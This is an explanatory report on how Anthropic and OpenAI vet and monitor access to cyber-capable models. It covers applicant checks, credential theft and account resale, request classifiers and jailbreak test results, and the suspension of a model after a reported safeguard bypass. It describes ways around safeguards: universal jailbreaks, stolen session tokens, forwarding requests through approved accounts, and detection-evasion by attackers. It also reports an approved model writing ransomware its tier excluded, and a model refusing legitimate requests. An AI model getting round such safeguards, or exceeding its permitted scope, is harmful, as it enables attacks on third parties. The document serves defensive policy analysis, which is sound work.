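The biggest gap in these checks is consent from the target's owner, which separates a penetration test from a crime. The hospital in the earlier example would normally give its tester a written scope for the patient portal. Anthropic's list of evidence for testing firms doesn't include such a document for each job. At most, a small firm submits a contract from a past job, which doesn't show consent for the next target. OpenAI likewise leaves users responsible for getting the owner's authorization and staying within it. Both companies thus rely mainly on the applicant's word that the owner has consented.

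In some cases, developers could ask for stronger proof that the target agreed to the test. For example, the hospital could place a code from the developer on its server, an approach based on Anthropic's check of cloud accounts. The published application steps at Anthropic and OpenAI don't include such a check for targets. It would also suit only some kinds of work. A researcher studying a web browser on a private computer doesn't attack anyone's live system, but an exploit from that research could work against millions of people who never consented.

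Intent is even harder to verify, because no document can show what someone will do next month. Red Team applicants must confirm that they carry out background checks on their staff, but a clean record doesn't rule out a first offence. A written description of the work is also easy to invent, and the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign could have put its cover story on a form. The form does at least tie a false description to a named applicant, who is then easier to ban and perhaps to prosecute. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse and uses them alongside its other safeguards.

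### What vetting achieves among 1,000 applicants

An imperfect check can still reduce the share of malicious users. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply, and 20 of them are malicious. Vetting stops 80 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the honest ones. The developer therefore refuses 16 malicious applicants and 98 honest ones, and admits 4 malicious applicants and 882 honest ones. The malicious share falls from 2 percent of applicants to about 0.45 percent of those admitted.

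That is a big improvement, but 98 of the 114 applicants the developer rejected, or 86 percent, were honest. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and most appeals would probably come from people who deserve access.

The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants refused | Malicious share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
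| No vetting | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Vetting stops 80% of malicious applicants | 4 | 98 | 0.45% |
| Vetting stops only 50% | 10 | 98 | 1.1% |
| Vetting stops 80% each time, but everyone may try up to three times | About 10 | About 1 | 1% |

The last row assumes that attempts are independent, with a malicious applicant having a 20 percent chance of success each time and an honest one a 90 percent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone whose national ID the software can't read may fail every time, and a reviewer who has spotted a false document should remember it. Still, the row shows the tradeoff in any retry policy. In this example, allowing more attempts lets in almost all the honest applicants, but also more than twice as many malicious ones.

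Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and encourages it if they have stronger evidence. OpenAI is stricter with individuals. They can try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

The number of malicious applicants matters too. If only 2 of the 1,000 were malicious, the same vetting would still refuse about 100 honest people but stop only one or two attackers. That is roughly 60 honest refusals per attacker stopped, compared with 6 in the original example. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an attacker could do with the access.

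A mistaken approval could do far more harm in some tiers than in others. With GPT-5.6, for example, Daybreak Red allowed advanced attack work that Blue almost entirely blocked. This justifies stricter vetting for Red, even if it turns away more honest applicants. The malicious share may also understate the danger, since the four who get through are likely to be better prepared than the sixteen who don't.

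### How often the checks go wrong

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a rejection rate or an error rate on its program pages, so outsiders can't replace the made-up numbers with real ones. In April OpenAI said it was expanding its program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Without the number of applicants, those figures don't show how many it turned away.

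Assessing Persona would take at least two error rates, how often it accepts forged documents and AI-generated faces and how often it rejects genuine ones. Both would measure only whether identities are real. The 80 percent in the example refers to malicious applicants, many of whom could apply with their own passports, so even a perfect document check might stop far less than 80 percent of them. A developer would have to compare its decisions with what approved users later did, and with a careful second review of the people it refused.

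OpenAI says it fixed a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and told their owners to reapply under current requirements. This suggests that the process had approved some people without checking them properly, but OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were involved or whether anyone misused them.

Complaints on OpenAI's community forum describe the opposite error. In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reports that Anthropic approved them for its program instantly, while OpenAI kept refusing them. A colleague on the same team got into OpenAI's program after a few tries on different devices. OpenAI's support staff replied that the program didn't allow retries or appeals.

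A user in another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, completed Persona's steps and then found that OpenAI had recorded the verification as failed. The user accepted that completing the steps isn't the same as passing, and asked only whether OpenAI's record matched Persona's result. In several replies, support restated the appeals policy without answering the question.

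These accounts come from people who had trouble, so they can't show how common the trouble is, and OpenAI may have had a good reason to refuse some of them. But they do show that a qualified applicant may be unable to find out whether OpenAI decided to refuse them or the software failed. That fits poorly with OpenAI's stated aim, reported by Help Net Security, of using objective criteria to decide who gets advanced capabilities.

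Banks have much longer experience with such checks. After verifying a customer's identity, they monitor transactions, and staff examine the alerts to decide which ones point to money laundering, as El Harras and Salahddine describe. Reducing false positives remains a major challenge. The review also cites a $2 billion fine against Danske Bank for serious failures to prevent money laundering at its Estonian branch, which shows that an institution can check its customers badly even when the law requires the checks.

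AI developers have less evidence than banks for judging whether they were right to approve a customer. A bank can see the payments that pass through an account, whereas a developer sees the requests and answers but may never learn what the customer did with an exploit afterwards.

### Privacy objections and people the checks exclude

Applicants must give some of their most sensitive data to a company they didn't choose. When Anthropic introduced ID checks for some uses of Claude in April 2026, some users worried that their data would be stored and used for other purposes, as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports.

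Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum needed and doesn't train its models on the data. Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. Contracts limit what Persona and other fraud prevention companies may do with the data, though Persona may use it to improve its own fraud prevention, according to another version of Anthropic's help page. Anthropic says that Persona deletes the data within set time limits, but its help page didn't give those limits, according to ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

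OpenAI has faced sharper objections, mostly to the general organization verification it introduced in 2025. In the forum thread *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a developer quotes a policy that lets Persona keep facial scans for up to three years after a person's last interaction with the company. The developer also points out that OpenAI can retrieve the identity documents from Persona. Another user argues that the check may violate European data protection law, because people can't freely consent to a face scan if they have no other way to get the service. That user isn't a lawyer, and the argument would be weaker for a program that gives access to dangerous capabilities than for ordinary model access.

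The first developer also argues that the checks don't work, since a determined adversary could pay someone else to complete them. That limitation is a reason to treat identity as only one of several gates, but the checks still have some use, because finding willing people costs money and leaves witnesses.

DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* describes a more serious allegation. In February 2026, security researchers published an investigation of code that they said appeared to send data collected by Persona to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. This remains an allegation, and even if such code exists, it wouldn't show that Persona had sent the bureau data about OpenAI's users, because Persona also serves financial companies, which are legally required to report suspicious activity to the bureau.

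That investigation appeared under pseudonyms, which many people in security use. To join either company's program as individuals, the researchers would have to give their legal names and faces to the company they had investigated. Some capable defenders will refuse, and a developer can't easily distinguish them from people with something to hide.

Other applicants are willing to show a document but don't have one that works. Anthropic's rules exclude anyone who has only a digital or temporary paper ID. In the forum thread *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a researcher in Saudi Arabia who is paid for reporting flaws describes about ten failed attempts with an ID card and a passport. A user in South Korea reports more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national ID. OpenAI's system then blocked the account before Persona could look at any document, so the passport the user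 had since obtained didn't help. The users say both countries were on OpenAI's list of supported countries.

OpenAI leaves such people few options. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, which covers its general ID checks, says the company can't make exceptions but offers help with technical problems. Daybreak isn't available in every region, though OpenAI says it may add more. People OpenAI turns down can still use ChatGPT. Anthropic allows several attempts, accepts a different government document if the first one fails, and provides a form for people who have used up their attempts.

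Small organizations face a similar problem with professional evidence. A new testing firm with no accreditation, forum membership or credit for finding a flaw can't qualify for Red Team Access until its registration is a year old, however skilled its staff are. Until then it can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover the penetration tests its customers pay for. The waiting period makes it harder to set up a company just to get access, but it does little to stop a well-funded group that can plan a year ahead.

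## Keeping access with the people who were verified

Anthropic and OpenAI check a person's passport and face when that person applies. After that, their systems recognize the account by something the user's computer sends, usually a session token or an API key. A session token is data that a browser keeps after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends to show which account it works for. Anyone with a working copy of either can usually use the account, even if they aren't the person who was verified.

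Suppose the hospital's tester passes every check on Monday, then on Thursday downloads a video game containing hidden malware. The malware copies the browser's session tokens and sends them to a criminal, who loads them into another browser and is signed in as the tester. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, explains that this bypasses the password and any second login step because the tester has already logged in. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security and so has an interest in the warning, but the warning is backed by specific data. Okta's researchers examined a collection of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies, as well as dozens of valid API keys.

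Unverified people can also get access without stealing it. A user can lend or sell an account, and an approved company can pass its access on to customers.

### Logins, keys and devices

A passkey replaces the password with a secret that the user's device holds and never sends. It works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to register at least one passkey on a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer. Nobody can copy the secret to another device, and the key must send signed information about its model so that OpenAI can reject unsuitable keys. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet the requirement. In August OpenAI announced that the rule would start on September 1, but its help page gives existing users until October 1.

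Signing in with a physical key protects the tester against phishing and stolen passwords, but not against theft of the session token that the browser receives after login. OpenAI also lets users keep an ordinary passkey as a second way to sign in, so an intruder who takes over the phone or password manager that holds it may not need the physical key.

An impostor can also try to get in through account recovery by claiming to have lost the key. For recovery, OpenAI requires a recovery key that the user saved earlier, followed by a 48-hour wait, and its support staff can't bypass either. As a result, someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. A user who switches the protection off can lose Daybreak approval and must then verify their identity again.

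Programs can't press a security key, so they have traditionally used API keys that work until someone cancels them. Developers often leave these keys in public code or mobile apps by mistake. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and keys. For Defense Access, Anthropic accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting API keys altogether on December 15.

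Customers can use short-lived credentials instead. As Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains, the customer's program presents a signed token from an identity system the customer already uses, such as Amazon's or Google's. Anthropic checks the token against rules the customer has set and returns an access token that soon expires. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* says this method leaves no permanent Anthropic key to leak.

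An intruder who controls the machine can still request new tokens as the old ones expire. Some malware already does something similar with logins. When a victim resets a compromised account, the malware steals the new session too. Seven days is also a long time for an attacker. In one break-in Anthropic investigated, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

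A developer can also refuse requests from network addresses that the customer hasn't listed. OpenAI requires such a list by default from customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through the API. A criminal who stole the key of the hospital's tester would then be unable to use it from their own computer, but could still use it by breaking into the tester's network and sending requests from there.

Managed devices are computers whose software and settings the employer controls. They make an approved user less likely to download the infected game, especially if the devices run malware protection. But that protection has to recognize the malware. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group using AI agents to check whether security products detected its tools, and to rebuild the tools until they went undetected.

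Seat limits and separate workspaces restrict how far access spreads inside a company. The seat limits in Anthropic's higher tiers stop an approved team from gradually adding colleagues from other departments. Anthropic won't attach a tier to a customer's default workspace in Claude Console, and OpenAI likewise excludes default projects. A leaked key from the hospital's appointment chatbot therefore can't be used to reach the security team's tier if the two use different projects. Neither measure stops an intruder who has taken over a security team member's account. Customers on Anthropic's Team plan can't separate users, so everyone on a customer's plan gets Defense Access.

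The requirements differ a lot between programs. In the table, phishing-resistant login means a second login step that a fake page can't capture, such as a passkey. Single sign-on means staff log in through their employer's system, which lets the employer cut off someone who leaves.

| Program | Login | API keys | Devices and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Physical security key registered | No special rule listed | No special rule listed |
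| Daybreak Red | Single sign-on | Must belong to an approved internal project | Listed network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber, by default |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Second login step; phishing-resistant from December 15 | Replaced every seven days; none from December 15 | No special rule listed |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant, with company accounts | Replaced every seven days; switched off in Claude Console | Devices the organization controls; limits on outgoing connections |
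| Anthropic Specialized Access | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on | As for Red Team Access | As for Red Team Access, plus managed devices with malware protection |

Anthropic can check some of this itself. Claude Console counts seats and keeps a workspace inactive until its key settings meet the rules. But Anthropic asks the organization to attest to its devices and network controls, so a careless applicant could be wrong about its own security and still get access.

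### Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. The group gathers information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

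The group reportedly combined a contractor's existing access with a correct guess about where Anthropic had put the model. The Next Web says an employee of an outside contractor seems to have helped at least partly, but The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says a member of the group used their own contractor login. Both articles retell Bloomberg's report, so neither independently confirms it.

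Bloomberg reported that the group used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the users avoided security work so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If so, a filter for hacking requests would have had nothing to flag. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

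Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model. The claims about the start date, the contractor's role and the group's harmless purpose rest on Bloomberg's reporting and its sources. So does an unnamed source's claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Press reports didn't identify the vendor, and in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Jungco described the full scope as unclear.

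In September, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. That fits the group's story, although Anthropic could report only what it had detected.

A physical security key would have done little if the contractor took part willingly. Limiting each login to particular models would have been more useful, because a contractor hired for other work couldn't have opened Mythos even after finding it. The vendor would have had to apply the same rule, and The Next Web attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's.

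David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen". Lindner reasoned that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies using the model, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. Lindner concluded that China must already have gained access, but offered no evidence beyond the Discord group's success.

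### Serving customers through an approved account

An approved company can deliberately give unverified people access. If a security firm put a chat window in front of Mythos and passed on every question, its customers would get the firm's access tier without Anthropic checking them. This is the main reason OpenAI bans resale and Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside service. Anthropic can remove a company that serves customers without approval.

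Anthropic's rules depend on how much control the customer gets. It accepts applications for managed services, where the firm's staff review the results, and for a "constrained product", which customers use themselves but which doesn't let them direct the model or see its raw answers. A constrained product relies on its design instead of a human reviewer, so a design mistake could let a customer steer the model. Anthropic allows such products only for defensive work, and only if it can retain records of their use.

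OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes a partner program in which the company's engineers help partners build and test their products, including the safeguards, before launch. Cisco, for example, is testing both Daybreak tiers in scanners that look for hidden threats in the tools AI agents use.

Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to these models, but customers still need the developer's approval. OpenAI, for example, must approve Daybreak customers who use Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic has limited its program on Bedrock to a small group of customers because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety warnings.

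Intermediaries are also attractive targets, because one break-in can yield keys to several developers' models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over such keys. The group then used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which it tried more than a dozen ways to reach, without success.

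These restrictions also have a cost for defenders, because each extra approval delays help for organizations that depend on outside services.

### The resale market

Criminals sell access to AI models at discounts of 70 to 90 percent, according to Kirk. Some resellers use fake sign-ups to collect free credits, and others use stolen accounts. Anthropic found brokers supplying stolen keys and session tokens to reseller networks, which rotate through them until they stop working. One account it traced relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. Stolen access also helps hide an attacker, because the activity appears under the real owner's name.

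These examples involve ordinary accounts, and an account approved for security work would probably be worth more. Criminals already exploit identity verification on other services. Anthropic describes operators who used automated sign-ups to get past identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, then stored the verified accounts for later use. In another scheme, criminals had victims complete a genuine identity check through a fake page, then took over the verified session.

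Passkeys make this kind of bulk fraud harder. Okta's researchers hadn't seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud they track. But an approved user can sell access without giving away the security key, by logging in normally and forwarding a buyer's requests from an approved computer. Every check on the login, device and network will still pass.

When Anthropic sees signs of resale, it can require the account holder to verify their identity again, and it bans those who fail. This should catch many thieves and brokers. It is less effective against sellers who verified the account with their own passport, because they can pass the check again.

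### How long misuse goes unnoticed

Anthropic and OpenAI don't state on their program pages how long intruders typically keep an approved security account. The nearest evidence is from ordinary API keys. In cases Anthropic investigated, attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using software that mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. Intruders could lose security accounts sooner if developers watch them more closely, but these figures also exclude undetected misuse, which could last longer. If Bloomberg's report is right, the Discord group used Anthropic's most restricted model for two weeks.

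Some owners learn of a theft only from the bill. Kirk cites a software architect who received a $25,000 bill and an organization that lost nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. Kirk recommends spending caps, which limit such losses but would do less against a criminal who needs only one attack. With access like that in the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, an intruder could finish the attack before a seven-day key expired, and the charge might not stand out on a security team's bill.

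## Automated checks on each request

A thief or reseller using an approved account can pass every login check, so providers also check what the account asks for. The model may refuse, or a classifier may intervene, before the user sees an exploit. Because a tester and a criminal may write the same request, these checks block some legitimate work and miss some attacks.

### From the request to the answer

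Suppose the hospital's tester has no access tier and asks GPT-6 Astra to write an exploit for the patient portal. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, a fast classifier scans each message to see whether it concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower AI model, called a safety reasoner, classifies the threat the answer poses and blocks the answer if the risk is high. This reserves the slower model for the conversations that need it, but messages the classifier misses never reach the safety reasoner.

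Astra may also refuse a request on its own. A refusal can still include some help. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to give the most useful answer it could without the high-risk details.

In higher-risk cases, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors patterns inside the model as it generates text. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check determines whether to block the rest.

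When a classifier flags a hacking request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic usually reruns the request on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Programs that use the API get a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback.

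Switching to a weaker model makes a false alarm less harmful, since the honest user still gets an answer. An attacker gets only the help the weaker model can give, and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. OpenAI used the same method in February 2026, when it sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2.

A visible switch shows attackers which requests trigger the classifier, which they can use to test its limits. For this reason, Anthropic at first hid its safeguards against another kind of request to Fable 5. It soon reversed the decision and apologized, because users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them (statement quoted in Willison, 2026).

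### How an account's record changes the rules

Repeated flags can lead to stricter treatment of the whole account. In February, OpenAI counted strikes against each account, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted-access program. OpenAI can now also put a risky account on Astra's stricter refusal setting, restrict the account's access to hacking abilities, or ban it.

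Customers who build products on OpenAI's models face an extra risk, because one user's behavior can affect all the others. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if suspicious activity passes a threshold, the customer may temporarily lose access to the model. If the customer labels each request with a code for the end user, OpenAI may instead block only that user, after warnings and a human review. Without these codes, the whole organization can lose access. The page mentions a seven-day period, and customers must contact support to regain access sooner.

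Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI keeps no record of their prompts and answers. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from these customers.

Users approved for an access tier face looser rules. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 7.4 percent of tasks that imitate an attacker under its normal safeguards and 76.9 percent with Daybreak Blue. With Daybreak Blue, it completed only 3.5 percent of the advanced attack requests that OpenAI uses to compare its tiers. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

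### Four categories of use

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort security work into four categories, which Anthropic published after it restored the model in July:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, hiding malware from security software, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
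| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, exploit development, gaining higher privileges on a system, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
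| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

The checks would block the hospital's tester from getting an exploit, because exploit development is high-risk dual use. The hospital's IT staff should get help installing the patch. A request to check the portal for well-known flaws could be allowed or blocked.

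The line between the top two categories depends on whether the work helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders use some prohibited techniques, such as hiding from security software, to test whether their own systems would catch an intruder. Anthropic still prohibits these techniques because they're common in real attacks and can do great harm.

Anthropic prefers to let Fable find and fix flaws that many models can find, but wants to block requests to find flaws that only Fable can find. This distinction is hard for a classifier to apply, since people may not know how difficult a flaw is to find until a model has found it.

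Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A request then has to look clearly safe to get through, so a slight misjudgment by the classifier is less likely to let a dangerous one past. The margin also limits some jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get round a model's safeguards. A weak jailbreak may only get answers to requests within the margin, and those answers are mostly harmless. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than it gave any earlier model.

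Anthropic uses narrower checks on models with weaker hacking skills. For example, Opus 5 users can still scan source code for flaws, but requests for exploits and penetration tests may go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic is also adding information to its checks about how far it trusts the account, which may help when the text of a request is ambiguous.

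### Why most flags are wrong

Classifiers have the same problem as vetting: when attackers are rare, most of the people they stop are honest. In a hypothetical example, users start 1,000,000 security-related sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. The developer can choose between a moderate classifier and a strict one:

| | Moderate: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | Strict: catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% |
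|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions flagged | 900 | 990 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 19,980 | 99,900 |
| Total flags | 20,880 | 100,890 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4.3% | About 1% |

The strict classifier catches 90 more malicious sessions but interrupts 79,920 more harmless ones, or 888 for each extra malicious session caught. That may be worthwhile when the request is for an exploit that could spread through hospitals worldwide, but it is hard to justify for debugging.

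Under the moderate setting, about 96 percent of flags are wrong. This may be acceptable if a flag only moves the user to a weaker model for one conversation, but such a flag is poor evidence for banning someone, which is one reason developers have people examine serious cases.

At both settings, a much larger share of flags is correct when malicious sessions are more common. If 10,000 of the million sessions were malicious, 31 percent of the moderate classifier's flags would be correct. A developer's figures therefore depend heavily on the mix of requests in its test.

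OpenAI published such figures for the safety reasoner it used with GPT-5.3-Codex. On user prompts, the system caught 77.8 percent of the content it was supposed to catch, and 37.1 percent of its flags were correct. On the model's answers, it caught 88.8 percent, and 24.1 percent of its flags were correct. Security experts labelled the test cases by hand. OpenAI chose hard ones, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and cases on the border between low and high risk. Requests in daily use should be easier to classify, but far fewer of them are malicious, so these figures don't show what share of flags are correct in daily use.

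Anthropic said in its launch post for Fable 5 that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also covers biology and attempts to copy the model, and it averages over many people who never ask about security. Anthropic warns users who do security work to expect frequent switches.

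### Blocked work and a case of ransomware

Graham Helton, who does red team work, ran into both kinds of error within days. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Helton asked Anthropic's coding agent in April to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The system blocked the request as prohibited hacking content. Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and got approval for dual-use work a few days later. The approval excluded ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware when Helton asked.

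This is one person's test, and Helton doesn't report whether the ransomware would have worked against a real network. Still, it shows that loosening checks for approved users can let through work that their tier forbids. Anthropic has since reorganized the program and moved it to newer models, so the same request might fail today.

### What jailbreak tests have found

In OpenAI's most prominent result, announced shortly before Astra's release, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used a fixed set of prompts written by AI models that OpenAI had instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks. The 95 percent confidence intervals are far apart, at 88.4 to 94.4 percent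 for Astra and 53.9 to 64.1 percent for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both figures are for the model without the classifiers that protect it in normal use, so a real attacker should succeed less often. The gap between them may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI designed the prompts to beat earlier models. But a real attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate OpenAI test, in which attackers could adapt over several turns and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt.

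GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, refused 87.5 percent of the same jailbreak prompts, but OpenAI says some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

Other tests look for a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of prohibited requests without a redesign for each one:

| Safeguards tested | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex's safety reasoner, on earlier models | Testers working for OpenAI | 1,375 hours | 6 universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones |
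| GPT-5.3-Codex | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About 10 hours | A universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside researchers in a bug bounty, which pays for reported flaws | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 | AISI | A brief first test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private testing organizations | Not published | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

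AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex worked on 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts allowed per request. Its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

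The hours in the table are a poor measure of safeguard strength because testers differ in skill. OpenAI noticed that its more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none. AISI made progress against Fable 5 in a short test, although the bug bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI's results over time are more informative. Computer Weekly reports that AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

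For Astra, OpenAI gave the four private organizations more information than an ordinary attacker would have, including which safeguard blocked each attempt. It counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if it got past the rules and the model could still do the work well. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them.

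The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with an automated attacker that made hundreds of thousands of attempts at 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. Three AI models judged whether each apparent success was real. Franco (2026) concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure." Most of the categories were unrelated to hacking, so this is weaker evidence about exploits than AISI's tests. By contrast, when one of Anthropic's partners tested hacking safeguards with simpler attacks, Fable 5 didn't comply with any of the single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

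### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It differs from Claude Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way to bypass those safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

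Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

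On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order under export control law that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

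Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Location data wouldn't have been enough, since the order covered a French engineer in California but not an American in Paris. Even an ordinary identity check might not have established citizenship, since a driving licence often doesn't show it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

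The government's case started from Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails between the public model and Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that it was hard to call a bypass minor if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. One official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A senior official quoted by IAPP called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

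Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access, but Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* says it was unclear how the officials had learned of this. If they were right about the bypass or the access, leaving the model online over the weekend could have given attackers time to do damage that a later fix wouldn't undo.

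Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that no safeguard in the industry could stop every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

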